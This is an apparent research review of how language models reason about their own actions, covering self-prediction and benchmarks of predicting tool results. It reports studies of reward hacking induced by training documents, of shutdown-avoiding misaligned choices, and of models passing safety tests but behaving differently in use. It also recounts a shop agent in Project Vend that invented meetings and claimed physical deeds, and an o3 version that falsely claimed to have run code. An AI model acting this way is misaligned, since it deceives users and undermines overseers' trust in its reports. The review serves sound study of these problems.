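Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that corrects the error with two signals. Training takes place in a live game with an expert who knows the variable hidden from the model. In each round, the model predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the model's position, and the model receives a penalty of −log P(the expert's action), which is large if the model gave that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this signal counterfactual, because nobody carries out the expert's action. The environment responds to the model's action, and a second, factual signal penalises the model in the same way if it gave that response a low probability.

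Suppose the model opens box 1 and the expert, who knows that the prize is in box 2, names box 2. Over many games the expert names each box equally often, so the model keeps choosing at random, which is the best it can do. Half of the boxes it opens contain frogs, so its prediction of the prize settles at 1/2. In longer games, the model's earlier actions depend on the hidden variable only through outcomes it has already seen, so they carry no extra information about that variable, and the model learns not to use them as evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way ends up treating its past actions as interventions when it makes predictions.

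The expert has to be available throughout and respond to situations the model creates, which recordings can't do. If a recording shows the expert opening box 2 and the model opens box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The trainer can't switch to another recording that begins with box 1 either, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. This is true even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events. A language model's reading consists of recordings, and Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

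Researchers have since solved this problem in special cases by making assumptions about the hidden variable. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* shows when a learner can recover the right behaviour without questioning the expert, and presents a method that did so in a set of small test problems. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes several methods for cases in which the hidden variable stays the same throughout an episode, and theoretical work on which causal diagrams allow an imitator to match the expert. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) still treats hidden variables as a central difficulty. Such assumptions would be hard to justify for internet text as a whole, because its writers knew many different kinds of things that they didn't write down.

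A trainer who only wants the model to predict its own results correctly can do without the expert. Douglas and colleagues prove that training the model on the real outcomes of its own actions removes the delusion. If the model opens a hundred boxes at random, it finds about fifty frogs, and its choices in these data are unrelated to where the prize was. The trainer doesn't need to know the hidden variable, but that variable has to vary independently of the model's choices, and the training data have to include the true outcomes. The model still lacks the expert's knowledge and finds the prize only half the time, but it now predicts that success rate correctly.

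### Expecting one's own later moves to be as poor as other people's

Douglas and colleagues also describe an error that can occur even when the model knows everything relevant about its surroundings. The model chooses its next move as though someone less competent would make the later ones. They call this error predictor-policy incoherence, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Their example is a card game with three rounds. In each round, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses.

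Suppose that a model learns from people who play at random. Those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to choose diamonds twice more by luck. Those who open with a heart win half the time. The model then has to play as a winner would, so it draws its opening from the openings of the successful players:

P(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

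Two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, so the model opens with a heart in two thirds of its games. Yet it would be sure to win if it opened with a diamond, because the only winners it has seen open that way then played two more diamonds, and it would do the same. Its choice of opening reflects how badly most people play after a diamond, which is irrelevant to how the model itself would play.

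The equivalent in server administration might be a repair that involves backing up the data, testing the fix on a copy and then installing it. If most people who attempt this skip a step and fail, a model could favour a crude restart that works half the time, even though it would have carried out all three steps correctly.

Retraining on the model's own games corrects this. The trainer lets the model play, keeps the games it wins and trains it on those. After a diamond the model now always wins, and after a heart it wins half the time, so diamond openings are twice as common relative to heart openings among its wins as among all its games. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of the better opening:

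| Player | Odds of diamond to heart as the opening | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | 1:1 | 37.5% |
| Model imitating the successful ones | 1:2 | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 83% |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% |

Imitating the winners at first makes the better opening rarer, although the model still wins more than the random players do. One round of retraining only brings that opening back to even odds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds and a win or loss at the end. The proof requires the starting policy to give every action some chance in every state. If nobody in the record ever opened with a diamond, and the model gave that opening a probability of zero, retraining on its wins would never introduce it.

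### Two experiments with small models

Douglas and colleagues tested both errors in small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They used the Decision Transformer approach, in which a model learns from sequences of play labelled with their results. It then plays by predicting the moves that would follow the label for success.

To study auto-suggestive delusion, they built a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five changed at random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they set each switch correctly the first time. The model could learn the ten fixed positions but not the five that changed. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, a model that had flipped them one after another had tried only four of the eight combinations, yet it was almost certain that the lock would open, as it did when an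 expert flipped those switches.

The researchers measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance, with zero meaning no difference. Training the model on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, cut this from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, as one would expect if nothing in its attempts revealed the next game's code. A model trained only on random moves succeeded 0.05% of the time, so nearly all of the skill came from the expert games.

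To study predictor-policy incoherence, they trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play to win against an opponent that moved at random. They scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after it trained on 10,000 of its own games, and to 0.83 after a second round. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had retrained only on games in which it moved first.

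The measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily. In games where the model moved first, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that incoherence vanishes in the limit. But it makes the better play weak evidence that incoherence had limited the model's play, because practice against a weak opponent could help for other reasons.

The sceptic's second premise is most precise when stated in terms of these two errors. A larger model that has read more of the same records would still make them, because they come from how the records were produced. But an agent that acts and trains on the results can stop making them, and Douglas and colleagues argue that the training that turns language models into assistants often removes them. They also suggest that developers could deliberately preserve the errors, so that a powerful model stays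 mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. The sceptic's premise would then be true of that model, but only until someone retrained it on its own actions.

### When the hidden variable is in view

Auto-suggestive delusion disappears if the context reveals the hidden variable. Once the model knows where the prize is, P(o | θ, a) and P(o | θ, do(a)) are equal, so it no longer matters whether the model treats its choice as an observation or an intervention. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small wherever observations reveal most of what the expert knew. An agent can often discover the hidden variable itself. If it reads the server's log before choosing a remedy, it knows what the administrators knew, and their success rate when restarting frozen programs is again a good guide to its own.

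Modern harnesses also label which text came from the model and which came from a user or a tool. These labels make it possible to follow Ortega and colleagues' advice to treat a word the model produced and the same word from another source as two different symbols. Even with the labels, a model needs training in which its own unsupported statements turn out wrong about as often as they should, so that it learns not to treat them as evidence.

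The errors should therefore persist mainly where an agent has little to observe, or where nothing contradicts what it has made up. Work from 2025 and 2026 broadly fits this expectation, though none of it isolates the prize-or-frog error.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. To see how models respond to their own mistakes, they replaced a chosen share of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers in the history, the more often models got the addition wrong at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct.

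The model could read the dictionary, so nothing in this task was hidden from it, and auto-suggestive delusion in its pure form is an unlikely explanation. Predictor-policy incoherence is a closer fit, since a page of wrong sums is evidence that the writer adds badly and will probably get the next sum wrong too. Sinha and colleagues similarly propose that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors.

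Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in text before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may shift a model from continuing a text towards succeeding at the task. But the harness also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the history, which could make each turn more independent of the last. Removing the earlier history helped models that didn't reason first, so the experiment doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

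Reasoning models still repeat facts they have invented. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models research questions over three turns and required references for every claim. When GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, reasoned before answering, it gave 152 false references in the first turn and repeated 19 of them (12.5%) later. Without reasoning, it repeated 34 of 166 (20.5%). For GPT-5, however, reasoning raised the share from 5.4% to 9.4%. A model can also invent the same false reference again independently, so these figures are an upper limit on how often the earlier answer caused the repetition.

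In the same tests, the overall rate of invented content rose from turn to turn for legal, medical and research questions but fell for programming. Fan and colleagues think it fell because programming conversations narrow from building something to fixing one function, which leaves less to invent.

Agents that search the web in many steps seem to build less often on things they made up. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined the planned steps of research agents on 100 questions chosen because they provoke invented claims. In the five agents whose plans were visible, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned steps rested on something the agent had made up earlier. We would expect such low rates if fresh observations limit the damage. The rare cases can still be harmful, because in the agents from Google and OpenAI more than 57% of the errors that led to later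 ones came in the first third of the work.

Passing text along a chain of models can reduce the amount of invented content. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that a score for such content fell from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the third. But each model worked on another model's answer, so the result is weak evidence of how a model treats its own.

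Reinforcement learning may also increase the number of made-up claims a model can build on. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models trained with rewards for the final outcome made more false statements while reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence for this, but also that researchers still disagree about models that have gone through the full course of training. It adds that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to decline a question they can't answer.

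These findings don't contradict the proof that retraining removes the delusion, because the proof assumes that the model sees the true result of each action. A failed restart returns an error or leaves the website down. An invented reference usually gets no response, and if the final answer is right anyway, the reward may reinforce the invention. Training an agent on its own actions could therefore correct what it expects from its restarts without changing its guesses about authors.

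An evaluator could test for the delusion by giving a model two histories of the same restart. In one, an administrator who has read the log chooses to restart the server. In the other, the model chooses to restart it without any information. A model that treats its own choice as an intervention should predict recovery less often in the second case. If it predicts recovery at the same high rate in both, it is relying on knowledge that only the administrator had.

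## Testing whether the model applies what it has read about AI systems to itself

Some of the text a language model reads is about language models, including papers that test earlier models, manuals for products that use them, news stories about their mistakes and a great deal of science fiction. An engineer might write, for example, that model X tends to restart servers without reading the log. For any other model, this is a third-person record like an administrator's forum post, but X could use it to predict or change its own behaviour. To do so, X would have to remember the description, turn it into action, and recognise that it is X.

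In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) describe a case similar to Perry's shopper, in which Brad Pitt has amnesia, reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, and doesn't look for it because he doesn't realise he is Brad Pitt. They call a model situationally aware if it knows how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts are about itself. They were concerned that a model that had read how a safety test works could pass it at the first attempt and then behave differently in use.

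### Acting on a description without examples

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description by training GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answered in German, for example, and Aardvark gave a country's international calling code. The training documents described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then gave the model a prompt that named one of the chatbots and asked a question, such as what the weather was like. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to draw on the description from its training to answer as Pangolin would. It also had to answer without first reasoning in text.

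Training on 300 identical copies of each description had almost no effect. GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, against 2% before training, and the researchers attributed this difference to noise in the automatic marking. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17%. Showing the model examples of other chatbots at work didn't help unless the training text also contained paraphrases.

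Berglund and colleagues did not establish why paraphrases matter. One possible reason is that a model can predict 300 copies of a sentence by memorising its words, but can predict 300 paraphrases more easily if it has stored what they have in common.

With enough training text, even the smallest models could say what each chatbot did when asked in a new form, but they improved much less at doing it themselves. This suggests that remembering the descriptions was not the main obstacle. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will act on a habit just because it can describe the habit correctly.

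In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. One set of documents linked the company to Pangolin and another described Pangolin's habit, so the model had to combine them. The best model scored 9%, although with one prompt the GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

These scores are low, and the models are now very old. The basic test also made recognition easy, since the prompt told the model which chatbot to be. It tested whether a model could behave as described once it knew whom the description was about. In real use, developers often provide the same information by naming the model in its instructions.

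Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when a model that has read about a behaviour can then try it out. They trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with this reward for each review y:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

The sentiment score ran from 0 to 1, and is_german was 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and named Pangolin, but didn't mention German. Models that had not read about Pangolin's habit never found the German bonus, and their reward levelled off at 0.94. Those that had read about it were answering in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, and their average reward reached 9.16.

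The description gave the model the idea of answering in German, and rewards for its own attempts reinforced the behaviour. Afterwards the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so it no longer needed the description. This result matters more to the sceptic's argument than the 17%, because a record that only occasionally changes what a model does can still be enough to start a process of trial and error that the model completes through its own interaction.

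### Training documents about AI since 2025

*Programming by Backprop* (2025) still described it as an open question whether models can learn procedures from descriptions in their training data.

*Programming by Backprop* covers procedures of every kind, including algorithms. There is now more direct evidence about descriptions of AI systems. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Hu, Wright and colleagues in January 2025, reports preliminary experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but never demonstrated it. The models then reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents.

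In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers intended. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding a shutdown.

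| Training text | Misaligned choices, on questions the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to situations they didn't describe, while those about misbehaviour had a small effect that didn't carry over. All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also chose it less often than the ordinary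 model, so training on descriptions of bad behaviour doesn't necessarily produce a badly behaved assistant.

The model applied what it had read about AI systems in general to itself once the prompt told it that it was an AI system. None of the invented documents was about that particular model. The model also only chose between written options, because models of this size can't use tools well enough for a realistic test.

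In May 2026, Anthropic reported a similar effect in its much larger Claude models. It trained them on documents about Claude's constitution, a text that sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Both improved Claude's behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training text. Together they cut misaligned behaviour in agent tests to less than a third of its previous level, according to *Teaching Claude why*.

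Text about other systems can change which actions a model takes, but it doesn't show what the model's own account allows it to do.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model can learn a lot about language models from its reading and still know little about itself. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In one task, the model is given a situation in which two decision rules apply equally well and has to say which it would use. General knowledge is little help because either rule would be reasonable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that all the models Laine and colleagues tested did only marginally better than chance. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the task shows that a test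 of self-knowledge needs questions that a well-read outsider couldn't answer equally well. Otherwise, a correct answer isn't evidence that the model knows itself.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with an outsider in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model questions about how it would respond to a prompt, without letting it write the response first. For example, if the prompt was a list of animals to continue, they might ask for the second letter of its answer. They trained the model on 30,000 such questions, using its real behaviour to determine the correct answers. Then they trained a different model on the same facts about the first, and tested how well each predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

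Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, although more capable, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write, then reporting a property of the result. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't work out a whole story before it produces the first word. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give up an answer when a user questioned it. Llama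 predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the trained models improved consistently only on a task that closely resembled their training.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself. The model may do best merely because the other models in the comparison were trained on different data and differ from it in many ways. The paper compared models' answers to questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect a nearly identical model's answers to match them.

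In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Binder and colleagues found a real advantage, but argue that self-simulation isn't introspection in the strong sense, because a model can simulate itself without representing its internal states as such. They raise a related objection to experiments in which researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. Four models with public weights often reported such tampering when the actual cause was an unusual prompt, so they may have detected only that something was odd. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

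Simulation would be enough for judging an agent, though. An agent that can work out which command it would write next knows something useful about its next action. The more serious difficulty is that an evaluator usually wants to know about a tendency, such as how often the agent restarts a server without reading the log.

### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested knowledge of such tendencies in nine models, including three frontier models. They used nine sets of tests covering behaviour such as giving in to pressure from users, lying, and breaking rules while using tools. The researchers measured how often each model did these things in different situations, and asked it to predict the rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general". A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would mean that the predictions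 rose and fell exactly in line with the model's behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were no guide to it.

| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Both columns show how well the answers matched the behaviour of the model that gave them. Asking the model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. When models could see the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. When the model saw a record of its own past behaviour, its predictions reached 0.19, but a different model with the same record reached 0.28.

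Naming the model did change its answers in one way. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models that saw only a description estimated their own rate to be, on average, 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. So if an evaluator asks an agent whether it would restart a server without reading the log, a reassuring answer is weak evidence of what that agent would do.

In some of the tests, all models behaved much alike, so each had little to know about itself in particular. In the tests of rule-breaking with tools, models differed a great deal but still didn't recognise their own tendencies. They saw only the start of each task in those tests, so part of the problem may have been that long interactions are hard to forecast. But that doesn't explain why models' predictions about themselves also had no advantage in tests with a single short answer. The frontier models were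 no clear exception, although the comparison can't rule out a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar think the models draw on a shared picture of AI assistants that they learned from text. That fits the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which models acted on what they had read about AI in general. It is also compatible with Binder and colleagues' result, because a model may be able to work out one short answer in advance, but its processing of any one prompt doesn't contain information about how often it does something across hundreds of situations.

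### Models that claim human actions

A model can also describe itself as the wrong kind of thing. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop, although Transluce had tested it without a tool for running code. This claim is ordinary in third-person records, because programmers who post a program's output have usually run the program on their own computers. A model that continues such a text without checking which tools it has will make the same claim.

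Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the other, longer case. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent could search the web, write messages, keep notes and change prices. It was told in its instructions that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

On March 31 the agent made up a conversation about restocking with an employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier, and overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address on television. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, it tried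 to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April 1 and recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to that record, security had explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal.

The agent's instructions described it correctly throughout, so a lack of information can't explain the episode. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered it, and notes that parts of the set-up were misleading. For example, the agent believed it was using email when its messages were going through the chat service Slack.

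Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) cites the blazer episode when asking why assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Anthropic compares a language model to an author or actor who can produce many characters, one of which is the assistant. On this view, a model could switch from playing the assistant to playing a human shopkeeper. The order of events would fit the auto-suggestive delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, because once the history contained a visit in person, its most likely author was someone with a body. One episode can't confirm this explanation.

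An evaluator can easily check both claims from outside by comparing the agent's account with the tool calls the harness recorded. Asking the agent to confirm its own account is less reliable, since the shopkeeper supported its story with a meeting it had invented.

### When the description is of an earlier model

Even accurate writing about AI can mislead a model that reads it, because most of it describes earlier models in other harnesses. For example, OpenAI gave the released o3 Python and other tools, so that version may be right when it says it has run code. A later reader who learns from the Transluce report that "o3 can't run code" has learned a fact about one test set-up that is false of the released product. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the two settings differ in both model version and harness, and a reader can't correct for those differences if the report leaves them out.

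Berglund and colleagues recognized that statements about an AI system could be out of date, mistaken or dishonest, and tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. They trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets and, for 40 of the chatbots, on evidence of which outlet was right. They then asked the model what 20 other chatbots did. When one outlet had been right 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's description in 92% of cases. But the model only had to repeat a description, not act on it, and it had evidence of which source was accurate. A new model's early training text contains no such evidence about that model, because people wrote the text before anyone had used the model.

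Old descriptions can also affect how a model behaves in tests. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a November 2025 Anthropic paper that found signs in some evaluations that earlier alignment papers in the training data had influenced the model's behaviour. When an evaluator reuses a published test, the model's behaviour may therefore partly reflect what it has read about its predecessors in that test.

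When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved at some narrow self-predictions. But the training also changed their behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before. Binder and colleagues had more success with single short answers. After they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, it predicted its new answers with 35.4% accuracy and its old ones with 21.7%, without having been trained on questions about the new ones.

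An evaluator can test directly whether a model relies on old descriptions of AI systems' tools instead of current information about its own. One test gives the model a tool that earlier models lacked, lists it in the instructions, and sets a task that requires it. If the model says it can't do the task, it is relying on what it has read about its predecessors. The reverse test removes a tool that earlier models had, such as the one for running code, and asks for a result that only this tool could produce. The model should say that it can't run the code, and it fails if it claims to have run it on a laptop.

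## Testing whether the model can predict what its tools will do

A model may know that it has a restart tool and still be wrong about what happens when it uses it. An evaluator can test this by showing the model the run so far and the next action, recording its prediction of the result, then running the action and comparing the two. The prediction has to come first, because a model that has already seen a permission error can easily explain it. In symbols, the model supplies the function f:

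predicted o_(t+1) = f(c, o_1…o_t, a_1…a_t)

Here c is the instructions and the list of tools, each a is an action, and each o is what the harness returned. The model has to predict the result of the last action, a_t.

### How well models predict recorded results

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) of the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, ran this test on a large scale. To build their test, AgentWorldBench, they had agents carry out tasks from nine established benchmarks in real environments, recorded every action and result, and drew 2,170 cases in seven domains from these runs. In each case, a model sees the run up to some point and the agent's next action, and has to write out what the environment returned.

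Another model, GPT-5.2, then compares the prediction with the real result. It rates the prediction from one to five on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness, and the researchers convert the average to a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the predictions were right. When the researchers tried two other models as judges, all three ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, but GPT-5.2 was the strictest, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute scores.

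| What the agent acts on | Best score | Model with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tools offered through MCP | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software projects | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld |
| Android apps | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Command line | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web pages | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld |

The best average across the seven domains was 58.7, from the larger of two models that the team had trained specifically to predict environments. Without that training, GPT-5.4 reached 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57.8. These scores date from June 2026, so current models may do better. All three judges gave their lowest marks for factual accuracy and their highest for format and consistency. A typical prediction looked like real output but got some facts wrong.

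### Wrong about how things work, or about how things are

A model can mispredict the result of restarting a server because it misunderstands the server software, or because it lacks a fact about this particular server. It may know that the server won't start with a stray bracket in its settings file, and still predict success because it hasn't seen the file. An agent can often find a missing fact by opening the file, but a misunderstanding is harder to fix because the agent doesn't know that it has anything to look up.

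AgentWorldBench separates the two problems in some domains. For the command line, the researchers told the judge that the model had no access to the real machine. If the agent prints a file it wrote earlier in the run, the prediction has to match exactly. If the file existed before the run, any plausible contents are acceptable, as are plausible version numbers and process numbers. The judge's instructions for software projects make similar allowances.

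The instructions for web search don't tell the model what a search will return. The judge compares the predicted results with those the search engine really returned, and a model would have to know much of the current web to get them right. The score of 37.8 mostly reflects a lack of facts that an agent would get by running the search, so it is poor evidence that models misunderstand search engines.

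Zuo and colleagues also wrote a set of tests with automatic checks. Some test whether the model predicts an error when an action can't work, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Others test whether it keeps track of earlier changes, for example by predicting the new contents of a file the agent edited several steps before. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

| | GPT-5.4, errors | GPT-5.4, earlier changes | Claude Opus 4.6, errors | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier changes |
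|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 88.7 | 53.7 | 81.0 | 56.1 |
| MCP tools | 84.5 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Software projects | 65.4 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 50.8 |

At the command line, both models were much better at predicting errors than at tracking changes, although they had been given all the information they needed to track them. Long histories can't fully explain this, because command-line cases are the shortest in the main benchmark, averaging 12,900 tokens, and both models tracked changes well with MCP tools, whose cases are the longest, averaging 59,300. The difference may arise because commands such as "cd" and "rm" often change the machine without printing anything, whereas many MCP tools return a record of what they changed, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

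When a model does keep track, it can predict results that depend on a long chain of causes. In one case, an agent requested data from a local web server and passed the reply to a program that formats it. The model trained to predict environments worked out that Node.js was missing from the machine, so the server had never started, the request would fail silently, and the formatting program would receive nothing and stop with a particular error. Failures like these are the sort of thing people write about in forum posts, but the model got the fact that Node.js was missing from earlier in the run.

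### Whose actions the models predicted

Claude Opus 4.6 performed most of the actions in AgentWorldBench. An older Claude model performed some of the rest, and three Qwen models contributed to the domains with graphical interfaces. Most of the tested models were therefore predicting the results of another model's actions. They were given a third-person record, though it came from an agent with tools rather than a human administrator.

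Opus 4.6 had no obvious advantage from having written most of the commands. In the four domains without a graphical interface, it averaged 55.3 and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.8. But this doesn't settle whether models predict the results of their own actions better, because GPT-5.4 might simply be the better predictor overall. To find out, an evaluator would need two models, A and B, that carry out the same tasks in the same harness. Each model then predicts the results of both sets of actions, from identical histories and without either agent's private reasoning. Writing s_AB for A's score on B's actions, the advantage of predicting one's own actions is:

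self-advantage = ½ [(s_AA − s_BA) + (s_BB − s_AB)]

Suppose model A scores 70 at predicting the results of its own actions and 66 on model B's, while B scores 64 on its own and 62 on A's. The self-advantage is ½ [(70 − 62) + (64 − 66)] = 3 points. Comparing A's two scores alone would be misleading, because A may favour simple commands whose results anyone could predict. The formula instead compares both models' predictions for the same actions, and averaging the two differences cancels out any difference in general skill. Binder and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether models could predict their own answers.

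A self-advantage of zero would mean that, given a command and its history, the model predicts the result equally well whether it or someone else typed the command. That would be good news for anyone who wants to use third-person records.

All the models in the benchmark had also been trained as agents or assistants, so their scores don't show how much they learned from text alone. To measure that, an evaluator could give the same cases to a model trained only to predict text. The test would still be imperfect because the public internet now contains many logs of agents' tool calls, some of which Zuo and colleagues collected as training data. The evaluator would have to remove such logs from the training text or use a model trained before they became common.

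The researchers report one measurement of how well a model predicts the results of its own actions. They had a 35-billion-parameter model work on command-line tasks and searched its reasoning for explicit predictions of what the next command would do. Its predictions were right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after further training on environment prediction. These figures cover only steps where the model chose to make a prediction, so they may overstate how well it would do if asked about every step.

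In one task, the same model had to set up a mailing list on a mail server, which kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. The model predicted that a new routing rule would fix this, reasoning that the server chooses a route before it checks the recipient, but the server checks the recipient first. The model tried one routing change after another until it ran out of time. It had seen the correct error message and knew which machine it was on, but it was wrong about how mail servers work, which people have documented thoroughly.

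### What success over many steps implies

An evaluator can sometimes tell from what an agent achieves that it has a world model, without asking it for predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned what its actions do.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state has to be reachable from every other, the agent needs at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of their results must not change over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ measures how far it falls short. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state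 to another, then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by making the agent choose between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, an evaluator might make the agent commit at the start to either a restart working more than 60 times in 100 attempts or it working 60 times or fewer. If restarts work 80% of the time, an agent that nearly always does the best thing will choose "more than 60". If the evaluator raises the threshold to 70, 80 and 90, the agent will switch to the other goal at about 80, so the evaluator can infer the success rate without the agent stating it.

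With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and to 6 points if it can handle 101. Even if the agent's chance of success is half the best possible, the limit for 101 steps is 8 points. Reliability over long sequences therefore implies accurate knowledge, but it guarantees less about rare events. If a restart corrupts the database 1% of the time, the limit for 101 steps with δ = 0.1 is 1.5 points, so the agent could satisfy the theorem and still assume that corruption never happens.

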